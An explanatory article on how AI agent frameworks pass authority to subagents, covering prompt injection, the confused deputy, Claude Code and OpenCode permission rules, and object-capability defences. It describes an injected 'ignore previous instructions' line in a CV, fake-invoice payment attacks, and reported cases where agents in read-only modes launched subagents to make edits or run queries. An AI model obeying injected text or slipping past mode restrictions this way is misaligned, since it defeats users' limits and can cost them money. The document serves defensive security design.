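# Limiting the authority that AI agents pass to their subagents

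## Delegation, authority and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, proposing actions that ordinary software carries out. Many agents now divide their work. One agent takes a person's request, starts subagents to handle parts of it, and combines their results. Each subagent needs some authority to do its part, such as permission to open a file or pay a bill, and in practice that authority comes down the chain from the person who made the request. Deciding how much authority to pass on, and enforcing that limit, is a computer security problem. One of the older approaches is object-capability security, in which a program can affect a thing only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and can pass on a more limited reference than its own.

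### How an agent starts other agents

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it descriptions of tools, which are functions it can call by name to do things like read a file, run a command or send a payment. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a toolkit built on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives the request, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, then writes an answer or a tool call, which is structured text giving the tool's name and the values to use. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call. In Anthropic's example, the task is to fix a program's failing tests. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then calls tools to read two files, edit one and run the tests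 again, and reports that they pass.

The software that runs the model's calls, not the model itself, accesses the file or the bank. It uses whatever passwords and keys it holds, and it can refuse a call before running it. The model learns about the task only through text, and the user's request arrives in the same stream as the contents of a web page or an email.

An agent can start another agent with an ordinary tool call. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the main agent (the orchestrator) calls a tool named Agent and gives it a written prompt. The new agent (the subagent) normally begins with an empty conversation, works through its own loop, and returns only its final message. Developers use subagents to keep the main conversation short and to run several jobs at once. The prompt is the only content the orchestrator passes down, but the subagent also inherits the orchestrator's tools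 unless someone lists which ones it should get. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a control for such hand-overs, observes that delegation passes on authority as well as data, and that the authority is harder to see.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers: the human user, the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the orchestrator, the subagents, and the services that the tools reach. The party that chose an action may therefore differ from the one that asked for the work, and both may differ from the software that holds the credentials. A bank that receives a payment order with valid credentials cannot tell from them who wanted the payment.

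### Permission, authority and names

Security researchers distinguish a program's permissions, which are what it may do directly with the access it holds, from its authority, which includes every effect it can cause, directly or through others. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read a system file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and nobody has broken a rule. His authority depends on the arrangement of permissions (Alice can read the file and talk to Bob) and on how Alice behaves.

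That second dependence is a problem for agents, because nobody can predict their behaviour well. An analyst can still trace every path along which an effect could travel and assume the worst about everything on the path. The resulting bound is loose but safe. It becomes tighter when the analyst knows for certain how some of the programs behave, so placing a small, predictable program between two agents can help a good deal.

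Computer systems record permissions in two main ways. An access control list is kept with the resource and lists the identities that may use it; when a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whose account it is running under. A capability is a reference, held by the program, that both identifies a resource and permits its use. (The word never means a model's skill here.) *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that it is misleading to see the two as one table read by column or by row, because their references point in opposite directions. An access control list refers to the program, so the program needs a separate way to specify the resource, usually a name such as a file path, which anyone can write down.

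Two Unix commands, also from Miller and Shapiro, make the difference concrete. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The copying program receives two strings of letters and must look the files up itself, so it has to run with the power to open any file that the user could have named. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but here the user's command shell opens both files first and hands them over already open. The program needs those two files and nothing else. (On an ordinary Unix machine it still runs with all the user's power. It just has no use for it.)

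`cp` relies on ambient authority, which is power that a program has because of who runs it or where it runs, and that it uses without presenting a specific grant. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone it recognises. An agent's tool call usually works like `cp`. The model writes a file path or an account number as text, and the software looks it up using its own credentials.

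### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of how this goes wrong, which he called a "nearly true story". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX.

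1. The operators wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX called STAT.
2. To make this possible they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory. That directory also held BILL, the billing records.
3. The compiler let each customer name a file to receive optional debugging output.
4. A customer who had come to know the name of the billing file supplied it as the place for the debugging output.
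5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had its licence, and let it write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

A stricter check of the compiler's identity would have changed nothing, because the operating system had identified the compiler correctly and the compiler did have the right to write in SYSX. Checking the customer's identity instead would have protected BILL but stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because customers weren't allowed to write to STAT either. The difference between the good write and the bad one was whom the compiler was acting for, but the request contained only a file name and the compiler's identity. The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it had no way to specify which one it was using.

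Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse BILL by name, but that would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program might open a file grew to include fourteen logical operators. Tymshare then let a program "switch hats" by declaring before each request which of its two authorities it meant to use. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

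With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the customer would give it a reference to the file for debugging output. The compiler would write statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second. A customer without access to BILL would have no reference to it to pass on, and typing its name would have no effect because the compiler never looks up files by name.

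According to Miller and colleagues, making naming and permission inseparable stops an outsider from getting at a resource merely by naming it to a more powerful program. But they caution that a deputy holding several references must still use each for its proper purpose, and no security model can force a badly written program to do so. Hardy's compiler was well placed to use its references properly, since its code already kept the statistics and the debugging output separate.

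### Prompt injection

A language model is much easier to confuse than a conventional program. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text in some material and follows it as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may obey. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises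 designers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what a confused one can do.

The attacker in this version only needs the agent to read what he wrote; he needs no account on the system and no secret file name. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often models attempt a forbidden action when injected text presents it as a necessary step in the user's task. Across 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized call 60% of the time on average, and the fifteen flagship models 19%. In a mock payment assistant, with an attack modelled on business-email fraud, two of the cheaper models attempted the attacker's payout in all ten trials. These attempts took place in a sandbox, where no money moved, and at least one flagship model made none. That is encouraging, but a success rate on one set of attacks puts no limit on what the next attack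 can do, and someone sending false invoices can keep trying.

The term "confused deputy" now covers two situations that call for different defences. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with administrative rights to the personnel database fetches them. The employee is in the same position as the customer in Hardy's example, and checking each action against the user's own rights would stop the access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which injected content causes an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purposes. A check on the user's rights may pass in this case, because the user may have every right to the resource and the person without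 rights is whoever wrote the injected content.

The confused deputy problem gets worse when agents delegate in chains. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models tend to trust upstream input because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. A subagent may therefore treat a bad instruction from a misled orchestrator like any other. Combining tools also makes the problem worse. An agent connected to separate services for email, files and shell commands has their combined powers, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that text in an email can then trigger a shell command.

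An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues note in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that agents have got around rules to finish their tasks. The cause hardly matters for limiting damage, because a payment to the wrong account is the same tool call whether the model followed a stranger's instructions or ignored its user's.

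### One invoice, three agents

Suppose Mara, who keeps the books for a small firm, asks an orchestrator to pay one supplier's invoice, up to 500 euros. She has connected the orchestrator to her mailbox and the firm's documents and bank account. The orchestrator starts a reader subagent to find the amount and payment details in the invoice, and a payer subagent to make the transfer.

| Subagent | What it needs | What it would hold if it inherited everything |
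|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read access to this one invoice, and a way to report back | Mara's whole mailbox, including sending; all the firm's documents; payments of any size to any account |
| Payer | One payment to this supplier's account, of at most 500 euros | The same |

Full inheritance gives control of the bank account to the reader, the one agent whose job is to read text from outside the firm. The invoice might contain a false claim that the supplier has changed banks and that 4,800 euros are overdue, and a misled reader could send the money itself. Mara's 500-euro limit would exist only as an instruction in a prompt, and the reader may never have received it.

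Giving the payer Mara's bank password would be even worse. Bucci and colleagues call that impersonation rather than delegation. Mara could not withdraw the payer's access without changing her password, and the bank could not tell from its records which of them had paid.

If each subagent gets only what the middle column lists, the reader has no permission to pay anyone. It still has some authority over the payment, because its report goes to the orchestrator, which instructs the payer. If the payer's capability allowed payments of up to 500 euros to any account, a false account number in the report could cost Mara 500 euros. If the capability instead fixes the account, using the number in the firm's own records and not the one on the invoice, the payer can at worst pay the right supplier the wrong sum, up to 500 euros. The orchestrator, however, still holds the mailbox and the whole bank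 account, and it reads the reader's report, which may repeat the attacker's text. Narrowing the two subagents' authority doesn't change that, so the limit has to begin with what Mara's request gives the orchestrator.

Mara cannot tell in advance which of the three agents will fail, or why. Can anything limit the chain's total effect (every payment, message and file change it could cause), even if any of its agents is misled or disobeys its instructions?

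## What a subagent receives in current agent frameworks

Mara's two subagents needed only one invoice and one payment between them. How closely a developer can limit subagents' access to what they need depends on the framework, the software that starts the agents and runs their tool calls. Anthropic documents its framework in enough detail to follow one delegation from start to finish. As of November 2026, the rules below apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and mostly to the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building other agents on the same software.

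### What the orchestrator passes down

The orchestrator's call to the Agent tool includes a prompt and the name of a subagent type. A type is a prewritten definition with a description, standing instructions and sometimes a list of tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the call's other settings cover things like which model to use and whether the subagent works in a separate copy of the code, but none of them selects tools. To give a subagent fewer tools, the orchestrator has to choose an available type that has fewer.

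The subagent receives its type's instructions, the prompt and usually the project's CLAUDE.md files, where people keep standing rules for the agent, but not the conversation. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, don't receive the CLAUDE.md files either, so any rule they need must be in the prompt. The payer receives the 500-euro limit Mara mentioned in conversation only if the orchestrator includes it in the prompt.

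In Claude Code, a subagent whose definition has no `tools` field gets most of the main conversation's tools. Claude Code withholds some tools from nearly every subagent, including those for asking the user a question and for ending the conversation. For subagents that run in the background, as most do by default, it also cuts the built-in tools to a fixed set, which still allows a subagent to edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. Claude Code leaves in place every tool connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents).

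These reductions mostly keep subagents from interfering with the main conversation and do little to limit damage. If Mara had connected her mailbox and her bank through MCP, the reader and the payer would each get access to both unless someone had filled in the field that restricts their tools.

### Narrowing the tools

A subagent's definition can list the tools to keep, in `tools`, or the ones to drop, in `disallowedTools`. An entry can name a single tool or all the tools from one MCP server. A careful author could give the payer only the bank's payment tool. Claude Code would enforce that limit outside the model, regardless of what the payer had read, which is much better than relying on an instruction in a prompt.

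But a tool list can only grant or withhold whole tools. Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called Bash, including `git push`, which publishes code changes. Adding `Bash(git push *)` to a subagent's `disallowedTools` to stop it from publishing removes its access to the entire shell. To block only that command, the user has to put a deny rule in the settings, which also applies to the main conversation. Mara would have the same problem, because a tool list can't specify "this account, at most 500 euros".

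Hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can refuse the call, can fill the gap. For Mara, a short script could compare the account and the amount with fixed values. Anthropic's own example is harder because a subagent for reading databases has full shell access, and a script searches each command for words that change data, such as INSERT or DELETE. Anthropic prints the script twice on one page, with seven forbidden words the first time and nine the second. The shorter version would let through a REPLACE command, which overwrites records.

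It also matters what happens when an author slips up. Claude Code usually refuses to start a subagent if nothing in its `tools` list matches an available tool, which is the safe way to fail. Other mistakes leave the subagent with more power than the author intended:

- Claude Code ignores a field name it doesn't recognise, without reporting an error. An author who misspells `disallowedTools` gets a subagent that still has the forbidden tools.
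- On macOS and Linux, if the author forgets to make a hook's script executable, the hook fails and blocks nothing.
- Until the user marks a project's folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in that project's subagent definitions but runs the subagents anyway.

Even when a subagent's tool list is correct, the subagent may be able to do more than the list suggests. Anthropic describes a research subagent with the shell and three reading tools as unable to write files, although a shell command can write one.

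### Modes and approvals

An agent may have a tool and still need approval to use it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the software checks each call against hooks, then deny rules, then the session's permission mode, then allow rules, and finally asks the user or runs the developer's own code. The mode sets the general policy. In plan mode the agent may only read and plan, and in default mode it asks for approval. `acceptEdits` approves file edits, auto mode has a classifier review actions instead of the user, and `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all approval requests.

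(The SDK also has an option called `allowed_tools`, which sounds like a limit but is only a list of tools to approve in advance. Anthropic warns that a developer who lists nothing there except file reading, and also turns on `bypassPermissions`, has approved the shell and file edits too.)

In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can set a permission mode, but the main conversation's mode can override it. If the main conversation is in plan mode, an ordinary subagent stays in plan mode. If the main conversation is in default mode, the subagent generally uses its own setting, but it cannot bypass permissions. If the main conversation is in `acceptEdits`, auto or `bypassPermissions`, the subagent runs in that same mode and Claude Code ignores the mode in its definition. In those three cases, defining a subagent as plan-only does not keep it read-only, though any tool list still applies.

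In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges a subagent's calls by the main conversation's rules. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic was making this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August.

When a background subagent needs permission, Claude Code shows the question in the main session and names the subagent. If the user's answer lasts beyond that one call, it applies to the whole session. For example, if the payer asks to use the payment tool and Mara approves it until the session ends, she also approves it for the orchestrator and any other subagent that holds the tool. She cannot give the payer alone an approval that lasts beyond one call.

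OpenAI made a similar choice in Codex, its coding agent. The code change *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* makes an approval that a user saves at a subagent's request carry over to other threads by default, to keep such rules consistent. This spares users from answering the same question repeatedly, and someone who gets too many questions may well stop reading them. But it also means that a user who approves a request from one agent grants the same approval to others they weren't thinking about.

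### Forks, grandchildren and the way back

Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far and gets exactly its parent's tools. By default the orchestrator can do this without being asked, though a user can forbid it with a deny rule. Forks are useful when a job needs a lot of background, because the orchestrator doesn't have to explain it all again. But if Mara's orchestrator had already read the false invoice, every fork it started would have the attacker's text in its context and access to the bank account.

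Ordinary subagents can start subagents of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, Claude Code won't start another while twenty are running, but it doesn't cap the total over a session. These limits control the number of agents, and hence much of the cost, but not what each agent may do.

Anthropic bases a subagent's starting tools on those of the main conversation, even when another subagent started it, so a subagent with few tools may start one with more. Anthropic also advises developers who want a reviewer to stay read-only to take away its Agent tool, which would be unnecessary if the reviewer's limits also applied to the subagents it starts. Developers can restrict which types of subagent the main agent may start, for example with `Agent(worker, researcher)`, but Claude Code ignores the same restriction in a subagent's definition.

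A subagent can even have tools that the main conversation lacks, because its definition can connect it to additional MCP servers. Mara could connect only the payer to the bank, so that the orchestrator, which reads the reader's report, would have no payment tool to misuse. The orchestrator would still have some authority over payments, since it writes the payer's instructions. But the payer's access would come from a file written in advance, so it would be the same for every invoice.

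When the subagent finishes, Claude Code scans its report before the orchestrator reads it. Anthropic lists three kinds of text that the scan looks for:

- imitations of the special tags that Claude Code itself uses, which it disarms with a backslash;
- lines that imitate the start of a new turn in the conversation, which it disarms the same way;
- mentions of permission settings, such as the one that bypasses all checks, which it leaves as written.

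It also adds a warning line for the fake tags and the permission settings. A header above the report states that any instructions or approvals in the report are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user.

These measures make it harder to disguise a report as a system message, but they don't stop a plausible lie. A false claim such as "The supplier has changed banks" contains no fake tag, so the orchestrator would receive it word for word. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work and report, and may catch the lie. Anthropic cautions that the scan is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach.

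The controls for taking access back from a running subagent are coarse. The user can refuse a single call or stop the subagent, and the orchestrator can also stop it. No message from another agent can change a subagent's permission settings. This is a sensible defence against injected requests for more access, but it also prevents the orchestrator from removing one tool from a running subagent. If an author tightens a subagent's definition, the change applies from the next delegation. A shell command that a subagent started in the background can keep running after the subagent's turn ends.

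### Read-only parents whose children could write

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a plan mode in which the agent may read but not edit. Around the end of 2025, a user saw a model in plan mode write in its reasoning that it could not make edits but could launch subagents that could. It launched them, and they made the edits. Plan mode didn't block the launch because starting a subagent isn't an edit.

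A test that the developers later added to OpenCode's source code explains how this happened:

1. OpenCode keeps permission rules in two places, on the agent and on the session.
2. Plan mode is an agent with a rule against all edits. Its session normally has no rules.
3. When that agent started a subagent, OpenCode passed on the session's rules and not the agent's. There were none to pass on.
4. The subagent therefore ran under its own rules, which for a general-purpose subagent allowed editing.

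The repair took several attempts. The first made a subagent inherit all of its parent agent's restrictions. This solved the original problem but broke setups in which a controller is forbidden to read files or run commands so that it only directs an executor, because the executor inherited those restrictions too. A second change passed on only the ban on editing.

This still broke teams in which an orchestrator that is barred from editing delegates to a subagent that should be able to edit. *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny* (OrShmuel22, 2026) proposed letting a subagent's explicit permission to edit override its parent's ban. The proposal was still awaiting review six days later, in late May. In June, OpenCode's *Changelog* listed a change that lets subagents use their own configured permissions again. Plan mode's ban may therefore no longer apply to a subagent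 whose definition expressly allows edits. The original report concerned the general-purpose subagent, whose definition does not expressly allow them.

A rule against editing can mean two different things, which made the problem hard for the developers. For the orchestrator, it means that editing is the editor agent's job. In plan mode, it is a promise to the user that nothing will change until she says so. Both rules look the same in the configuration, so treating every such rule the same way will be wrong for some users.

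A July release of OpenCode changed the default so that subagents cannot launch subagents of their own, though the main agent can still launch subagents. Version 2.3.0 also made subagents run in the background by default, so several can work at once while the user does something else.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, had a similar problem. Its Ask mode should keep the agent from running commands or changing files. In July 2026 a user reported, in *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, that the agent had started a shell subagent with instructions to connect to a local database and run queries. Ask mode didn't prevent the launch, and the user stopped it by hand. The user describes an attempted launch, but the respondent on Cursor's forum accepted that the queries ran, so it isn't quite clear how far the subagent got. The respondent agreed that the restriction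 should apply to subagents, mentioned similar reports and asked for details so that someone could file an issue, but didn't announce a fix.

An earlier forum complaint about a January 2026 version, *Subagent readonly flag doesn't work*, describes a more basic fault. The user had correctly set the limit on the subagent itself by marking it read-only, but the software didn't enforce the setting, and the subagent edited code when asked.

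### How often users report it

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting agent failures. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They listed the kinds of failure described in a sample of posts, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. A model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure across 4,367 posts.

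"Unsanctioned delegation", in which an agent exceeds what the user authorised when it hands work to subagents, accounts for 42 of those instances, or 0.6%. Only two categories are rarer. The 42 also include cases in which agents started unnecessary subagents, so the number of complaints about excessive permissions may be smaller.

This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often delegation goes wrong. Nobody counted the delegations that went right or the failures that users missed. The model that sorted the posts also missed some failures. When checked against human labels on 95 posts, it was nearly always right when it flagged a failure (average precision 0.95) but found only about two thirds of them (average recall 0.66). The posts are also self-selected and come mostly from communities interested in coding.

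To test the weakness of self-reports, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. How often a category appeared on Reddit had practically no relation to how many participants reported experiencing it (rank correlation of 0.03).

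Participants considered unsanctioned delegation one of the failures that are serious but hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so this is thin evidence about any one of them, but the rating is plausible. When a subagent has far too much access but does its job properly, its user has nothing to post about, so the low count is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

The most common longer-term response to failures that participants had experienced was to change the agent's instructions (36%). Participants who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to change permissions. Rewriting an instruction is quick and often works well enough, but it is a weaker remedy than changing permissions when the agent is a subagent, because the new instruction may never reach it.

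### Where the limit is attached

Claude Code and OpenCode both enforce their limits in software outside the model. They differ in where a subagent's access comes from.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode after the May 2026 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Default inheritance | The main conversation's tools, with two reductions, and its permission mode | The subagent's own configured permissions, minus what the parent's session forbids and any edits forbidden to the parent agent |
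| Who can narrow it | The definition's author; the user or the organisation, for a whole session | Whoever configures the agents or the session |
| Who enforces it | The software that runs the tool calls | The software that runs the tool calls |
| Whether narrowing reaches grandchildren | Session-wide deny rules do; a subagent's own tool list apparently doesn't | Inherited bans do, because they become part of each subagent's session |
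| Whether anyone can withdraw access mid-task | The user can refuse a call or stop the subagent; an SDK developer can change the session's mode | The user can cancel the run |

Other frameworks also let a subagent have more or less access than its parent. In LangChain's Deep Agents library, file rules written for a subagent replace the parent's rules, and a subagent without its own rules inherits the parent's, according to the library's *permissions* reference entry. A developer can therefore confine a subagent to one folder, or give it access to the whole disk even if its parent is confined to one folder.

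OpenCode's plan mode and Cursor's Ask mode limited the parent agent, but the subagent's access did not come from the mode. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the read-only parent had no permission to edit, but it had the authority to edit through any child it could start. To preserve such a limit, developers must copy it to each new agent, on every route by which an agent can start. If they miss a route, the child ends up with more power than its parent, with no visible error.

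By contrast, the Unix shell can open a file and pass it to the command `cat` already open. If a subagent started with nothing and could use only what its parent handed over in this way, a parent with no means of editing could not pass one on, whatever mode the parent was in. Developers would still forget to hand some things over, but the subagent would then be unable to do its job, and somebody would notice when the task failed.

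## The object-capability rules and what they guarantee

Under object-capability rules, nobody has to copy a parent's limits to its children, because a program can obtain access only in a few known ways. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes them for a simple model of computing. Everything of interest in the model is an object, including files, bank accounts and running programs. An object consists of code and a private store of references to other objects. It can affect another object only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and the message can include references as well as data.

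A capability is a reference to anything except plain data. The rules don't cover plain data, such as the number 7, because anyone who works out a number can use it. For the same reason, a password isn't a capability in this model.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

1. Initial conditions: the object already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
2. Parenthood: an object that creates another gets a reference to it, and at that moment nobody else has one.
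3. Endowment: the creator can supply the new object with any references that the creator itself holds.
4. Introduction: if the orchestrator holds references to both the payer and an invoice, it can send the payer a message that contains its reference to the invoice.

These four ways are the only ways to get a reference. The payer cannot reach the bank account by writing its name, the way Hardy's customer reached the billing file, and the orchestrator cannot pass on a reference it lacks. An orchestrator that starts a subagent can send it messages, but the subagent can't reply unless the orchestrator has given it a reference to send replies to.

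Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". To see why, we can draw each object as a point and each reference as a line, ignoring for now which end holds the reference. Parenthood and endowment attach a new point only to its creator and to things the creator already had lines to. Introduction adds a line between two objects that were already connected by a path through the introducer. None of these steps can join two separate parts of the drawing. So if no path initially connects the reader to the bank account, the reader can never affect the account, however long the programs run and whatever text they read.

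(The argument has to ignore direction because an object with no references of its own can still receive one from somebody who has a reference to it.)

This guarantee is strong, but it rarely applies directly to a chain of agents, because the orchestrator is usually connected to everything. If Mara's orchestrator holds the bank account and also talks to the reader, there is a path between the two, so the drawing alone can't rule out the reader getting the account. A designer can get a tighter bound that is still safe by putting a small, predictable program at each point where two parts of the drawing meet.

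All this holds only if the platform, the software that runs the objects, closes every other route. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a reference. In Java and Smalltalk, two objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. Miller also warns about "magic names", names in newly loaded code that the platform connects to a power not supplied by whoever started the code. The file names that `cp` looks up on Unix are an example, and an agent with a shell tool can use them too.

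### Wrapping the bank account

Suppose, then, that the platform gives agents only the references in the code below. Suppose also that a small ordinary program, which no agent can alter, holds the firm's bank account. It creates the root grant, the first capability in the chain, from a supplier and a limit. (How it gets these from Mara's request is a separate problem.)

```
function make_payment(account, supplier, limit):
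    left = limit
    function pay(amount):
        if amount <= 0 or amount > left: refuse
        left = left - amount
        account.transfer(supplier, amount)
        return "sent"
    return pay
```

Whoever receives `pay` can call it but cannot look inside it to get `account` or change `left`. Passing on a capability that allows less than one's own is called attenuation, and it needs no support from the bank.

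Without the function's test for amounts of zero or less, a payment of minus 1,000 euros might raise the remaining allowance. The function reduces `left` before it contacts the bank, so a failed transfer uses up allowance instead of leaving room for a second payment. The platform must handle one call at a time, or two simultaneous calls could both pass the check. The function returns a word rather than the bank's receipt object, because a receipt might include a reference to the account.

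To be able to withdraw the payment capability, the program can put a second object in front of it. David Redell described this pattern, the caretaker, in 1974. This version is slightly simpler than Miller's, which can also switch access back on:

```
function make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    function forwarder(message):
        if not enabled: refuse
        return target(message)
    function revoke():
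        enabled = false
    return (forwarder, revoke)
```

The program that serves Mara then needs three lines:

```
pay = make_payment(firm_account, supplier_on_file, 500)
(payment, stop) = make_caretaker(pay)
start orchestrator with (invoice, payment, report_to_mara)
```

The orchestrator can wrap `payment` in another caretaker before starting the payer and keep the new `revoke` for itself. It could then cut off the payer mid-task while keeping its own access, which Claude Code's present controls don't allow. It could also add a wrapper with a 430-euro limit if that is the amount on the invoice. Nobody has to coordinate these layers. In a similar example from Miller, one party limits a channel, another adds its own off switch for a component it doesn't trust, and both policies hold although neither party knows about the other's.

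A caretaker is not enough when the thing behind it hands out further references. Suppose the reader has to search the supplier's folder for the invoice, and that opening a file in the folder returns a reference to the file. If the reader opens ten files and the orchestrator then revokes the folder, the reader still has the ten files. A membrane deals with this by wrapping everything that passes through it:

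```
function make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(thing):
        if thing is plain data: return thing
        function forwarder(message):
            if not enabled: refuse
            reply = thing(message with every part wrapped)
            return wrap(reply)
        return forwarder
    function revoke():
        enabled = false
    return (wrap(target), revoke)
```

Each file now arrives inside its own forwarder, and a single call to `revoke` disables all the forwarders. The membrane also wraps references that the reader sends inwards, so the two sides cannot bypass it even if they cooperate. Plain data goes through unwrapped, because revocation cannot undo what the reader has already read.

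A membrane limits how long access lasts but not what that access allows. If the folder gave out a reference to the whole bank account, the membrane would pass on every order to that account until somebody revoked access. Mara still needs something like `make_payment` to limit the access itself.

### What a compromised payer can do

Assume the worst about the payer: an attacker chooses everything it does. It holds the payment capability, a reference for reporting to the orchestrator, and a way to start subagents. It might try the following:

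- Pay the attacker. The payment function takes an amount and nothing else, so the payer has nowhere to put an account number.
- Pay 4,800 euros. The function refuses.
- Pay the supplier 500 euros for an invoice of 430. This works, and Mara will have to ask for 70 euros back.
- Start twenty subagents and give each of them the capability. All twenty references lead to the same `left`, so together they can still spend only 500 euros. If the platform had instead copied a 500-euro limit to each subagent, they could have spent 10,000.
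- Pay nothing and report success. This works too. The rules limit what the payer can do and cannot make it do its job.
- Leak information to the supplier. If somebody has told the payer a secret, it can spell it out in a series of small payments.
- Send the orchestrator a false message. This works, and the result depends on what the orchestrator holds.

In this arrangement the orchestrator holds only the invoice, the same capped payment and a way to write to Mara. An attacker who controls all three agents can still pay only this supplier, and at most 500 euros in total.

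The chain has one more route to the money, through Mara. She has full power over the account, and a compromised orchestrator can write to her claiming that the supplier has changed banks and needs 4,800 euros at once. In the drawing she is a point like any other, joined to both the orchestrator and the bank, and no code limits how she may act on a convincing message. The bound also requires the wrapper, the platform and the account number in the firm's records to be correct, but these are much easier to check than the behaviour of a language model.

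### Whether anyone can calculate the limits

An analyst can easily trace three agents by hand, but would want a general method for a larger system. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no method can always finish and give the right answer for every system.

An access matrix has a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program), a column for each object, and rights such as "read" in its cells. The system's designer writes commands that change the matrix. Each command carries out a fixed series of basic operations, sometimes only if certain cells contain certain rights. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right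 into a cell that didn't have it. Before checking for safety, the analyst should remove the subjects she trusts not to give the right away, since otherwise an owner's power to share a file would make almost every matrix unsafe.

The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues use one subject for each cell of the tape, and each subject "owns" the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights to itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's current state. For each possible move, a command checks for the required state and symbol and replaces them with the new ones. If the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates another subject.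 The right that represents the final state therefore enters the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state, so a general test for safety would also tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The construction needs a designer who can write any commands, commands that can test several rights at once, and a number of subjects that can grow without limit. Harrison and colleagues said that the result shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems, since it only means that they must consider restricted or individual cases. Miller complains that readers often take the result to mean that nobody can ever decide safety.

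| Restriction on the system | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing may ever be deleted or destroyed | No |
| The same, and each command tests at most one right | Yes |
| Each command performs a single basic operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the question, so it probably takes exponential time |
| No command may create anything | Yes, but again probably in exponential time |
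| Take-grant rules only | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) reviews the later work that produced the results for systems without deletion. The original proof for single-operation commands wrongly assumed that deletion makes no difference there. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake and supplied a corrected proof in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

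The take-grant model is the closest of these to object capabilities. It represents a system as a graph and has four fixed rules. A subject with a "take" right over another party may copy any right that party holds. A subject with a "grant" right over another party may give that party any of its own rights. Subjects may also create new parties and give up rights. Designers cannot add commands, so they cannot build a Turing machine.

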